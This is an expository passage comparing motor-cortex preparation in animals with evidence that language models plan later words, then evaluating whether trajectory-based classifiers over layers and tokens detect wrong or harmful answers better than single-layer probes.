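A written answer also influences answers to other questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 models pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. The experimenter filled in the first answer as "Yes" or "No" and measured

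coupling = log-odds of "yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "yes" after a first "No".

If the log-odds for the second question are +1.0 after "Yes" and −0.5 after "No", the coupling is 1.5. A negative coupling means the first answer makes the opposite answer to the second question more likely. The two conversations differ in exactly one token, so that token must cause any difference in the log-odds.

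Most of the effect depends on one direction in the residual stream, which is the same across topics within a model. Removing it left at most 17% of the coupling, whereas removing a random direction left at least 75% in the models trained to follow instructions. The direction's influence on the next answer is less consistent. In one version of Qwen3-4B, changing the system prompt reversed how the attention heads responded to the direction.

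In the Qwen models, Armstrong also found that restoring the "Yes" state at the answer token reproduced nearly the whole coupling until 35% to 65% of the way through the network, and much less after that. By then, information from the first answer had already reached later tokens. The influence therefore passes from one token to another in the middle layers, and a readout that followed only depth or only token position would miss part of this path.

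A model can carry forward both the words it has written and a cache of internal vectors for earlier tokens, which later tokens read through attention. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) pushed a model's states toward a more positive tone while it wrote descriptions of its options. This made the model favour the option it had described more positively, even when it reread the same text without the push. Applying the push only while the model built its cache from neutral text also shifted its choices.

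In an ordinary run, the text determines the cache, so the two always match, but an experiment can create a mismatch. If a researcher changes a number in the model's reasoning but keeps the old cache for the sentences after it, that cache still contains information about the original number. If the answer then stays the same, it may look more settled than it is.

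## How can a plan be held before it is carried out, and can it be found in a model?

A monkey that has seen a target and is waiting for a go signal already knows where it will reach. Neurons in its motor cortex fire differently for different targets during the wait, but the arm stays still. Many of these neurons connect directly to the spinal cord, so neuroscientists have had to explain why this *preparatory activity* doesn't move the arm. A similar question arises when a language model writes a rhyming line. If the model has already selected the last word, it has to keep that word available while producing the earlier words.

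### Activity that cancels out

According to an older explanation, preparation is a weak version of the activity that causes movement, too weak to set off the muscles. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, proposed a different one. They found that while a monkey held still, the changes in its motor cortex cancelled out in the combined signal to the muscles. If x is the population state and W holds the weights with which the muscles read it, the muscles receive

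m = Wx.

A direction v in state space is *output-null* if Wv = 0. Moving the state along v then leaves the muscle activity m unchanged, because W(x + v) = Wx. Directions that do change m are *output-potent*.

Suppose one muscle receives the sum of two neurons' firing rates. At a sum of 10 it holds the arm still, above 10 it pulls the arm right, and below 10 it lets the arm swing left.

| Situation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum (muscle) | Difference |
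|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Waiting to go right | 8 | 2 | 10 | +6 |
| Waiting to go left | 2 | 8 | 10 | −6 |
| Going right | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Going left | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

While the animal waits, the muscle receives the same input under both plans, but another brain area can distinguish them if it reads the difference between the neurons' activity. A quarter turn of the state around (5, 5) is enough to carry out either plan, because it converts the difference into a sum. Rotations like those in motor cortex during reaching could do this.

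Kaufman and colleagues found evidence that the same mechanism works between brain areas. It largely explained why preparatory activity is weaker in primary motor cortex than in the premotor cortex that feeds into it.

Quiet muscles during preparation are weak evidence for this account, because a large population of neurons has far more null directions than potent ones. With 200 neurons and two outputs, at least 198 dimensions are null, and a random change of state has on average only 1% of its squared length in the other two. To support the account, preparatory activity must avoid the potent directions more than chance would predict.

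Lebedev (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cortical activity in the null space*, argues that this account contradicts some earlier results. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* describes a different mechanism for rapid eye movements, a gate in the brainstem that blocks the command until the right moment. The two mechanisms could work together. In the circuit model of *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, preparatory activity moves slightly out of the null space at first, so the hand would drift unless a gate prevented it or the model also penalized early movement.

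### Why prepare at all?

Holding a plan without moving takes some coordination, and a network could avoid it by waiting for the go signal before starting to plan. Schimel, Kao and Hennequin (2024), in *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models*, tested whether waiting would be worse. They simulated a network of 200 neurons that drove a two-jointed arm and could receive outside inputs before or after the go signal. They then used a computer to find the inputs that minimized a combined penalty for distance from the target, movement before the signal, and strong inputs.

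The best solution used preparation. With delays longer than about 300 milliseconds, the total squared size of the inputs was about 1.3 times as large before the signal as after it. Preparation made the reaches faster and reduced the effort. Longer delays brought little further benefit, because early inputs faded before they could help. The same network could also reach the target without preparation. The model was also given the time of the signal in advance, which monkeys often don't know.

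*Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* reports that preparatory events are similar however a movement starts. This suggests that preparation is a normal stage of movement that can be very short, so waiting may not be its cause.

### From waiting to moving

Inagaki, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A midbrain-thalamus-cortex circuit reorganizes cortical dynamics to initiate movement*, studied what a go signal does to a plan. A touch on the whiskers told mice whether to lick left or right, and a sound 1.2 seconds later told them to go. The researchers recorded 5,136 neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex and described the activity with three directions in state space:

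- The *delay direction* separates left from right during the wait.
- The *response direction* separates left from right after the sound.
- The *go direction* separates activity before the sound from activity after it, and is nearly the same for left and right.

Activity changed along the go direction about 20 milliseconds after the sound and along the response direction after about 30. The mouse began to move after about 64. The evidence for a switch is that the pattern of neurons that distinguished left from right was stable throughout the wait and then changed. Some neurons reversed their preference, which wouldn't happen if the sound only amplified the preparatory activity. The right angle between the delay and response directions isn't evidence for a switch, because Inagaki and colleagues defined the response direction to be perpendicular to the delay direction.

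The sound carries no information about which way to lick, so the direction has to come from the plan. To test this, the researchers used light to activate midbrain neurons that signal the sound to the cortex through the thalamus. A pulse of 5 or 10 milliseconds often made the mice lick, and they licked in the instructed direction even when the light reached only one side of the brain. The response was stronger when activity along the delay direction was stronger. When the researchers disrupted these midbrain neurons, the mice behaved as if there had been no sound.

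When the researchers instead silenced cortical neurons that project to the brainstem, activity along the go direction still changed, but the mice didn't lick. Once the silencing light went off, they licked the correct way, so the plan had survived while the movement was blocked.

A signal that starts a movement can also appear in areas with different functions. Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018), in *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex*, compared these two areas in monkeys that made the same reaches after a cue, at a time of their own choosing, or to intercept a moving target. The neurons' average activity was very similar in the two areas, with correlations above 0.9. Both areas also showed a large shift just before movement that was nearly identical for all reaches.

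The two states changed in different ways. A linear model explained 84% and 76% of the variance in the state's rate of change in the two monkeys' motor cortex, but only 22% and 52% in their supplementary motor area. Activity in the supplementary area also depended on which of the three task rules applied, while in motor cortex the task rule accounted for only 2–3% of the variance. An experimenter who saw only the shared shift would know that a movement was about to start, but not which movement or why it started then.

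### Where could a transformer keep a later word?

A transformer produces next-token scores at every position, so a word it will need six tokens later must not come out now. One solution, similar to the output-null account, would be for the state at the current position to hold the later word in directions that barely affect the next-token scores. Attention at later positions could then read it from there.

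However, few directions are exactly silent. The scores are W_U Norm(h_L), and a direction v is silent in the final state if W_U v = 0, which gives one equation for each token in the vocabulary. Gemma-3-27B has 262,208 tokens and a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions (Ma and Rui, 2026, *Where's the Plan?*), so v would have to satisfy 262,208 equations with 5,376 unknowns. Unless the equations are highly redundant, the only solution is v = 0. Motor cortex, by contrast, has many more neurons than there are muscles to control.

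There are small exceptions, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged and the normalization removes most changes in the state's length. But these offer far too little room to store which of thousands of words is coming.

The test therefore has to compare small effects. An experimenter could add a vector for a later word (the plan vector) to the state at one position, then measure how much the next-token probabilities change and how much the log-odds between two candidate words change six tokens later, with the text in between held fixed. Random vectors of the same length would serve as controls. Suppose the plan vector and the random vectors change the next-token probabilities by the same small amount, but the plan vector shifts the later log-odds by 3 and the random ones shift them by 0.1. The plan vector would then affect the later word while barely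 affecting the next token. Earlier work on counting gives a reason to think that directions with this property exist, since the models in that work held the correct count in directions almost perpendicular to the ones the output matrix uses.

A transformer has a second way to hold a planned word without outputting it. Attention in layer 31 at a later position reads the earlier position's state after layer 30, and no later position reads the earlier position's final state. A plan could therefore be fully visible in the middle layers, where later tokens can use it. The last layers could then remove it before the output step, so testing only the final state would miss it.

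### A plan is more than a prediction

Decoding a later word from a model doesn't show that the model planned it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no plan.

They set two conditions. In *forward planning*, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write text that leads up to it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this would be forward planning only.

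*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between planning and improvisation. A model that improvises writes a line word by word and chooses a rhyme when it reaches the end.

Hanna and Ameisen first looked for plans that reach one token ahead. After the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

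They then used *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that break an MLP's computation into more interpretable features. Deleting the features for "accountant" and similar words made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the models had wrongly chosen "a", even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Most of this influence went through other features that promote "a" or "an", so it wasn't just due to the "accountant" direction resembling the output direction for "an".

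### The rabbit at the end of the line

The best-known evidence for a longer plan comes from a team at Anthropic, which studied its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words before the rhyme to suit the new ending.

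The team also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. But it found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the method misses some plans. Since "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, the model may not have chosen between them yet.

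Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's states over lines with one rhyme, such as "-ing", and over lines with another, such as "-ight". They added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages to the state at a single token near the end of the first line. In nearly all the models, this steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the models rhymed correctly without it. In Gemma2 9B, a line that had ended "where true joy will sing" became one that ended "bathed in a golden light". Steering the models at the end of questions that a single noun could answer changed both the noun and the words leading up to it, such as "a" or "an".

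To check whether the second line led up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the second line's last word, then had the models fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters. That seems too strong, because the second line shares a topic with the first, and a poem about darkness may make "night" likely whether or not the model planned it. Steering is a fairer test because it changes the rhyme while keeping the first line the same.

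### Reading the first line again, or reading a plan?

Where the experimenter changes the state also matters. Any model that rhymes, even one that improvises, has to get the sound from the last word of the first line. Changing the state at that word is like changing the evidence, so it should change the rhyme whether or not the model has a plan. Changing the state at the line break is more informative, because the line break has no sound of its own.

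Ma and Rui compared the two positions in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Linear probes at the line break predicted the final word of the next line, which was eight tokens away on average. In ordinary text, probes trained to predict eight tokens ahead did no better than predictions based on word frequencies. The line break's advantage over the next token grew with model size. In Gemma, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

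They then patched states between prompts such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt's last word. The table shows the highest rate from patching any single layer.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | near zero |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | near zero |
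| Gemma-3-27B | high in early layers | 63%, at layer 33 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at its line break. In that model, patching the last word stopped changing the rhyme around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to change it. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. Patching only the path through these heads changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, while patching random sets of heads had no effect. These estimates come from only five pairs of prompts, and the rates at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. Steering experiments, which used more data, showed the same contrast between the three models.

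In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the probes found information about the rhyme at the line break, but the models barely used it. In the planning studies, this is the clearest case of information that predicts later text without controlling it.

Hanna and Ameisen's results for couplets support the same conclusion. In the larger Qwen-3 models, features near the end of the second line directed attention back to the end of the first, where the rhyme's features were active. Replacing those features changed the rhyme in about 40% of cases, while the models normally rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. The words in between also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme more likely. With the replacement still in place, the models produced the new rhyme equally often after the original words and after the changed ones. So these models showed forward planning but little backward planning.

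The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes had features for a specific word a few tokens before that word, such as "night" before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suspect that ordinary training does little to encourage planning further ahead, because it supplies the correct next token even after the model has predicted the wrong one. Training in which models have to continue from their own mistakes might encourage planning. These studies don't show how far ahead newer and larger models plan.

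### What would show commitment to a plan?

A model could satisfy both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions and still drop its plan as soon as the text took another turn. Commitment to a plan requires three things:

1. The later word is readable in advance.
2. Replacing it redirects the text that leads up to it.
3. After some point, a stated class of new context no longer changes it.

| Study | Readable in advance | Redirects the text before it | Withstands new context |
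|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku | yes, in about half of the poems | yes | not tested |
| Maar and colleagues | yes: the rhyme, or the noun that answers a question | yes, though for rhymes partly by steering the first line's last word | not tested |
| Hanna and Ameisen, "a" or "an" | yes | yes, one token ahead | not tested |
| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | the rhyme's sound | the words change but don't suit the new rhyme better | not tested |
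| Ma and Rui | yes, in the largest models | the rhyme changes in Gemma-3-27B; words before it not measured | not tested |

Gemma's handoff comes closest to meeting the third criterion. After layer 30, changing the state at the first line's last word no longer changes the rhyme. But this doesn't test the criterion, which concerns new text at later tokens, because the change is to earlier evidence at a deeper layer. When an answer stabilizes during reasoning, it is also unclear whether the criterion is met.

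An experimenter could test the third criterion with the carrot poem. The model writes the first few words of the second line, the experimenter inserts a phrase that makes "habit" a better ending than "rabbit", and the model finishes the line. Repeating this after each word would show when the phrase no longer changes the ending to "habit". The phrase must leave both endings grammatical, and the stated class should exclude direct orders, since a model that obeys an order to end with "habit" may still have been committed to "rabbit" under weaker pressure.

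One more control would separate the effect of a plan from that of the words already written. After "like a starving", "rabbit" is likely even if the model has no plan. The experimenter could suppress the "rabbit" features at the line break, keep the same partial line, and insert the same phrase. If the model still ends the line with "rabbit" just as often, the written words explain the ending. If it does so only when the features are left intact, the ending depends on the plan.

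## Does the path through the layers tell more than the best single layer?

One practical use for a model's internal states is detecting wrong answers. If a probe on one well-chosen layer detects errors as well as a classifier that follows the state through all the layers, the path adds nothing to detection, though it may still help describe how the model works.

Because the prompt and the weights fix every state, the path can't contain information that the prompt lacks. It can help only by making information easier for a small classifier to read. Suppose errors are readable at layer 12 for some questions and at layer 20 for others. A probe on either layer alone would miss some errors, while a classifier that reads both could catch them all.

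### What a fair comparison needs

A classifier that reads the whole path should have to beat several competitors:

- *The best single layer.* Fixing the probe at the middle layer may handicap it, while picking the best of 32 layers by their test scores flatters it. Researchers should choose the layer on separate data.
- *All layers joined without order.* This classifier gets the same states as one long list. Even a linear one can use the change between two layers, since w · (h(l+1) − h(l)) = w · h(l+1) − w · h(l). If it does as well as the path, reading several layers helps but treating them as a sequence doesn't.
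- *The model's own confidence.* The output probabilities are available without any probe.

All of them should read the same tokens and be tested on questions from datasets that none of them trained on. The test sets also need to be free of shortcuts. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* leaves out two popular datasets, TriviaQA and HaluEval, because choosing the shortest answer was right 88.8% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.9% on HaluEval.

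### Reading only the changes

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) gave models a question followed by one candidate answer and tried to tell from the models' states whether the answer was correct. They began with simple measures of the path, such as the length of each step and how sharply the path turned. None consistently matched the model's own accuracy, even though the researchers used the correct answers to look for useful patterns.

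They then trained an LSTM, a small recurrent network that reads a sequence one item at a time, on the *displacements*

d(l) = h(l+1) − h(l).

It read the first token's displacements at every layer, then the second token's, and so on, so its sequence mixes depth with token position. Using displacements is meant to cancel out whatever stays the same from one layer to the next. For example, if correct answers in the training data often contain the word "water", a probe may learn to detect that word. The word's contribution to the state is mostly constant across layers, so it should largely disappear from the displacements.

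However, the displacements hide less than this suggests. Adding them up gives

d(0) + d(1) + … + d(l−1) = h(l) − h(0),

so an LSTM could reconstruct every state except for the starting vector.

Damirchi and colleagues trained classifiers on each of eight datasets and tested them on the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the LSTM transferred better than a linear probe in all eight cases, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. The probe read only the final token at the middle layer, so for three of the training sets the researchers also tried each of the last 16 layers. Even the best of these, picked with hindsight, raised the probe's average by only about 1 to 2 points and left it 4 to 9 points behind the LSTM.

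The table shows which parts of the path mattered. The scores are average accuracies on datasets that the classifier didn't train on.

| What the classifier reads | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| One state: final token, middle layer (linear probe) | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| Displacements at the middle layer, all tokens | 70.4 | 70.8 |
| Displacements at all layers, final token | 73.7 | 76.1 |
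| Displacements at all layers and tokens, order ignored | 73.2 | 72.8 |
| Displacements at all layers and tokens, in order | 79.3 | 76.3 |
| States at all layers and tokens, in order | 83.6 | 76.6 |

The third row is the cleanest test of depth, because that classifier reads the same token as the probe. Reading all layers gained 3 to 5 points. Order seems to help too, but the order-free classifier processed each displacement separately and averaged the results, which discarded information about which layer each displacement came from. Joining the displacements into one list would keep that information, but the table doesn't include a classifier that does this.

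In these results, displacements were also not consistently better than states. The same LSTM did better with states after training on ARC-Challenge, and about equally well with either after training on ARC-Easy. It did clearly better with displacements only after training on a third dataset, OpenBookQA (76.8 versus 69.9).

One of the LSTM's results looks suspicious. It scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, after training on the science questions in ARC-Challenge, but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. The formatting of the answers may have given it a shortcut. Without BoolQ, its lead over the probe would shrink from 8.8 points to 4.2.

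The model's own answers were also a strong competitor. When Llama saw a few worked examples and all the options, it averaged 75.7%. The LSTM beat that average after training on three of the eight datasets. (It had the harder task of judging each candidate without seeing the others.)

### Putting the location back

The same displacement can mean different things in different places. If a decision variable rises from −0.5 to +0.5, the favoured option changes, but if it rises from −3 to −2, it doesn't. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* argues on such grounds that displacements alone leave out part of the computation. It combines three readers:

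- The *motion* reader is the LSTM from *Truth as a Trajectory*.
- The *direction* reader takes the states of the answer's tokens at six layers, scales each to length 1 and joins the layers into one list.
- The *region* reader reduces the final token's states at those layers to one of 128 learned codes, which gives only a rough location.

This study used a fairer probe, choosing its layer on separate data (layers 13 to 16 of Llama's 32). It counted a question as correct only if the right candidate outscored all the wrong ones. In transfer, the combined detector scored 10 to 21 points higher than the probe and 7 to 12 points higher than the motion reader, depending on the training set.

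The two studies agree that location helps to interpret motion, since states often did at least as well as displacements in the earlier one. They conflict on how well displacements do alone. For Llama trained on ARC-Challenge, *Truth as a Trajectory* reports that displacements beat the probe by 8.8 points on new datasets, while in the later study they trailed it by 0.9. In that later study, the motion reader still won on Llama with the other five training sets. But averaged over three training sets, it only tied with the probe on Qwen2.5-14B, where the earlier study had found leads of 9 to 17 points, and it trailed by 2.5 points on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The advantage of displacements evidently depends on details such as the test sets, scoring and training, which all differed between the studies, so it's unclear what caused the gap.

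To see what each reader contributes, the researchers trained a version of the detector in which each reader has its own score. The table compares these scores with those of the single-layer probe, all after training on ARC-Challenge. The task in Story Cloze is to identify the right ending to a story. FACTOR-expert contains texts with one fact changed, and VitaminC involves checking a claim against evidence.

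| Test set | Single layer | Motion | Direction | Region | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 69.0 | 59.4 | 73.2 | 64.7 | 75.1 |
| Story Cloze | 91.3 | 81.6 | 94.8 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| FACTOR-expert | 44.9 | 40.3 | 69.5 | 41.1 | 57.2 |
| VitaminC | 64.5 | 60.3 | 53.1 | 55.9 | 65.0 |

The direction reader is close to the missing comparison, because it combines several layers and ignores the motion between them. On the first two sets, it accounted for most of the improvement over the single layer. On FACTOR-expert, which has only 236 questions, adding the other readers made the result worse. Motion was more useful on VitaminC, but all three readers together barely beat the probe there.

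So the best-supported advantage comes from reading several layers, and following the state from one layer to the next adds less. The advantage of several layers still needs to be checked against an ordinary probe on the same six layers and tokens, because the direction reader also uses more tokens than the probe and isn't linear. The combined detector did better with six layers from the middle third of the network than with all 32, averaging 75.6 on the reasoning sets compared with 74.0.

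Whether any of these readers beats the model's own confidence depends on the task. On the reasoning sets, the combined detector was right 73% of the time, compared with 55% for choosing the candidate with the highest probability per token under Llama. On three sets where the wrong answers differ from the right one by a single fact, Llama's probabilities were more accurate by 5 to 14 points. The detector's lead on the reasoning sets may be overstated, because Llama scored each candidate without the other options in the prompt. This gave 45% accuracy on ARC-Challenge, compared with 65% in the earlier study, where the prompt included all the options along with examples.

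### Predicting what people find difficult

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, asked whether the path predicts how people behave. Many people think of Chicago before Springfield when they have to name the capital of Illinois. The researchers used the logit lens to follow the log-odds of the correct answer over the tempting one through the layers of 18 language models. They defined two measures:

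- *Change of mind* is how far the log-odds recover from their lowest point below zero. The recovery counts only up to zero, so it measures how strongly the model favoured the wrong answer before dropping it.
- *Time to decision* is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead, or the last layer if it never does.

If the log-odds at four layers are −0.5, −2.0, −1.0 and +1.5, the change of mind is 2.0 and the time to decision is layer 4.

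Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, although the change of mind measure was not higher in tests of logic and gender bias. In the capitals task, OLMo-2 13B typically favoured the tempting wrong city in the middle layers and the capital in later ones. The small GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B favoured the capital throughout.

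The researchers then predicted human accuracy, response times, use of the backspace key and mouse movements. Their baseline was a regression on four measures of the model's final output, including its entropy and the log-odds. Adding a measure taken across layers improved many of the predictions, including when the baseline came from the middle layer instead. Two vision models gave similar results on distorted images. Larger models didn't always predict human behaviour better.

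This is reasonable evidence that the path contains information the output doesn't, but it doesn't compare the path with the best single layer. Each baseline used one fixed layer, so a measure taken across layers could do better just by including a more informative one. Some of the measures are also sums over layers, which would be the same if the layers were reordered. The time to decision does depend on order, but the logit lens can show an answer later than the model reaches it.

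### Following a probe along the text

The same question applies to the path through the tokens. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) ran a probe after every token of a model's reasoning to predict whether its final response would be harmful or its answer to a maths problem wrong. They summarized the resulting curve with features such as its trend, variability and last value, and trained a second classifier on these. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, given here in percent.

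The baseline probe kept the highest value that each of its internal features reached at any token. This pooling ignores token order, but it raised the average AUROC for harmful responses from 72.0, for a probe on one token, to 92.5. The curve features added little where the pooled probe was strong, but they added 21.7 points on average in the 34 of 112 combinations of model and data where the pooled probe scored below 70.

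Some of these gains come from comparing classifiers trained on different data. On Aegis, a set of harmful prompts, the pooled probe for Qwen3-14B scored 72.6. Curve features raised this to 81.0 when their classifier was trained on the same data as the probe, and to 89.4 when it was trained on Aegis itself. The probe was not trained on Aegis, so only the gain to 81.0 fairly measures what the curve adds.

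In mathematics, the features improved performance by 6.3 points on kinds of problem absent from training. They gave no improvement for the five Qwen and Llama models when the classifier was trained on one maths dataset and tested on another. The classifier also came close to its peak performance after the first 5% of the reasoning. A model has probably not made its mistake by then, so the classifier may be detecting difficult problems instead of errors.

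The probe drew on several layers but only matched or slightly outperformed single-layer probes. Reading more layers therefore doesn't always bring the gains seen in the studies of correctness above.

### Comparing rules of motion instead of shapes

Systems with different rules, such as a double well and a line attractor, can follow similar paths, and standard comparisons miss the difference. *Procrustes analysis*, for example, turns one set of states to fit another as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, developed *dynamical similarity analysis* (DSA) to compare the rules themselves:

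1. Join each state with several earlier ones into a longer vector x. In this larger space, a linear rule can describe complicated motion more accurately.
2. For each system, find the matrix A that best predicts the next vector, x(t+1) ≈ Ax(t).
3. Turn the axes of one system to make the two matrices as similar as possible, and measure the remaining difference:

d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖,

where C ranges over rotations and reflections.

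Suppose A₁ halves the first coordinate at every step and keeps 90% of the second, while A₂ keeps 90% of the first and halves the second. Swapping the axes makes the matrices identical, so d is 0 even though the two systems move in different directions. If A₃ halves both coordinates, its distance from A₁ is 0.4, and no rotation can reduce that distance.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 recurrent networks on a memory task that all of them solve with the same arrangement of eight attractors. Procrustes analysis separated the networks by architecture, but under DSA they were nearly identical. In the opposite test, they gave three different systems (a double well, a line attractor and a single point attractor) inputs that made their average paths match. DSA still distinguished the systems, because random noise revealed how each one responded to small disturbances.

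*Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) notes that researchers have to tune the number of earlier states the method uses. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) add that two similar systems can look different if they receive different inputs, so their version, *InputDSA*, separates out the effect of the input before comparing them.

No one seems to have applied DSA itself to a transformer's layers, and there are reasons for caution. DSA assumes that states are evenly spaced in time and that one rule governs every step, but each layer has its own rule. For the memory task, Ostrow and colleagues joined 75 earlier states, more than twice the number of layers in Llama 3.1 8B. A forward pass also has no noise, so an experimenter would have to add small disturbances.

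Kayal and Dashti made the closest attempt in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026). For each of 57 school and professional subjects, they fitted one matrix to all the steps between layers in Qwen2.5-3B, then compared the main directions of these matrices. A subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, against 24% by chance. On five subjects, the matrices predicted the next state with an average error of 19%, but assuming no change gave only 24.5%.

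It is also unclear whether these directions describe motion. Every prompt passes through the same layers with the same weights, so the fitted matrices can differ only because the prompts' states lie in different regions. The directions may just show where each subject's states are. One could test this by comparing them with the directions along which the states vary most. Recognizing a subject is also easier than telling a right answer from a wrong one on the same subject.

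*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) also found a problem with measuring how slowly disturbances fade across layers. The InputDSA estimator expresses this as an eigenvalue between 0 (they fade at once) and 1 (they never fade). In a simulated chain of stages that each pass a signal only to the next, the true eigenvalue is 0, but the estimate was about 0.5. A transformer's layers form such a chain, so the paper doesn't rely on this measure across depth. It does apply the measure across generated tokens in five language models. None of them showed a change comparable to the one in the rats that Luo and colleagues recorded, where disturbances faded more slowly after commitment.

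Researchers already know each layer's rule in a single model, so DSA would be more useful for comparing two models that count the same clicks. Their states may have different numbers of dimensions, so coordinates can't be matched one to one. An experimenter could take a short stretch of layers from each model, add the same kinds of small disturbance, and reduce both sets of states to the same number of dimensions before fitting the matrices. A small DSA distance would suggest that the models process the evidence in similar ways.
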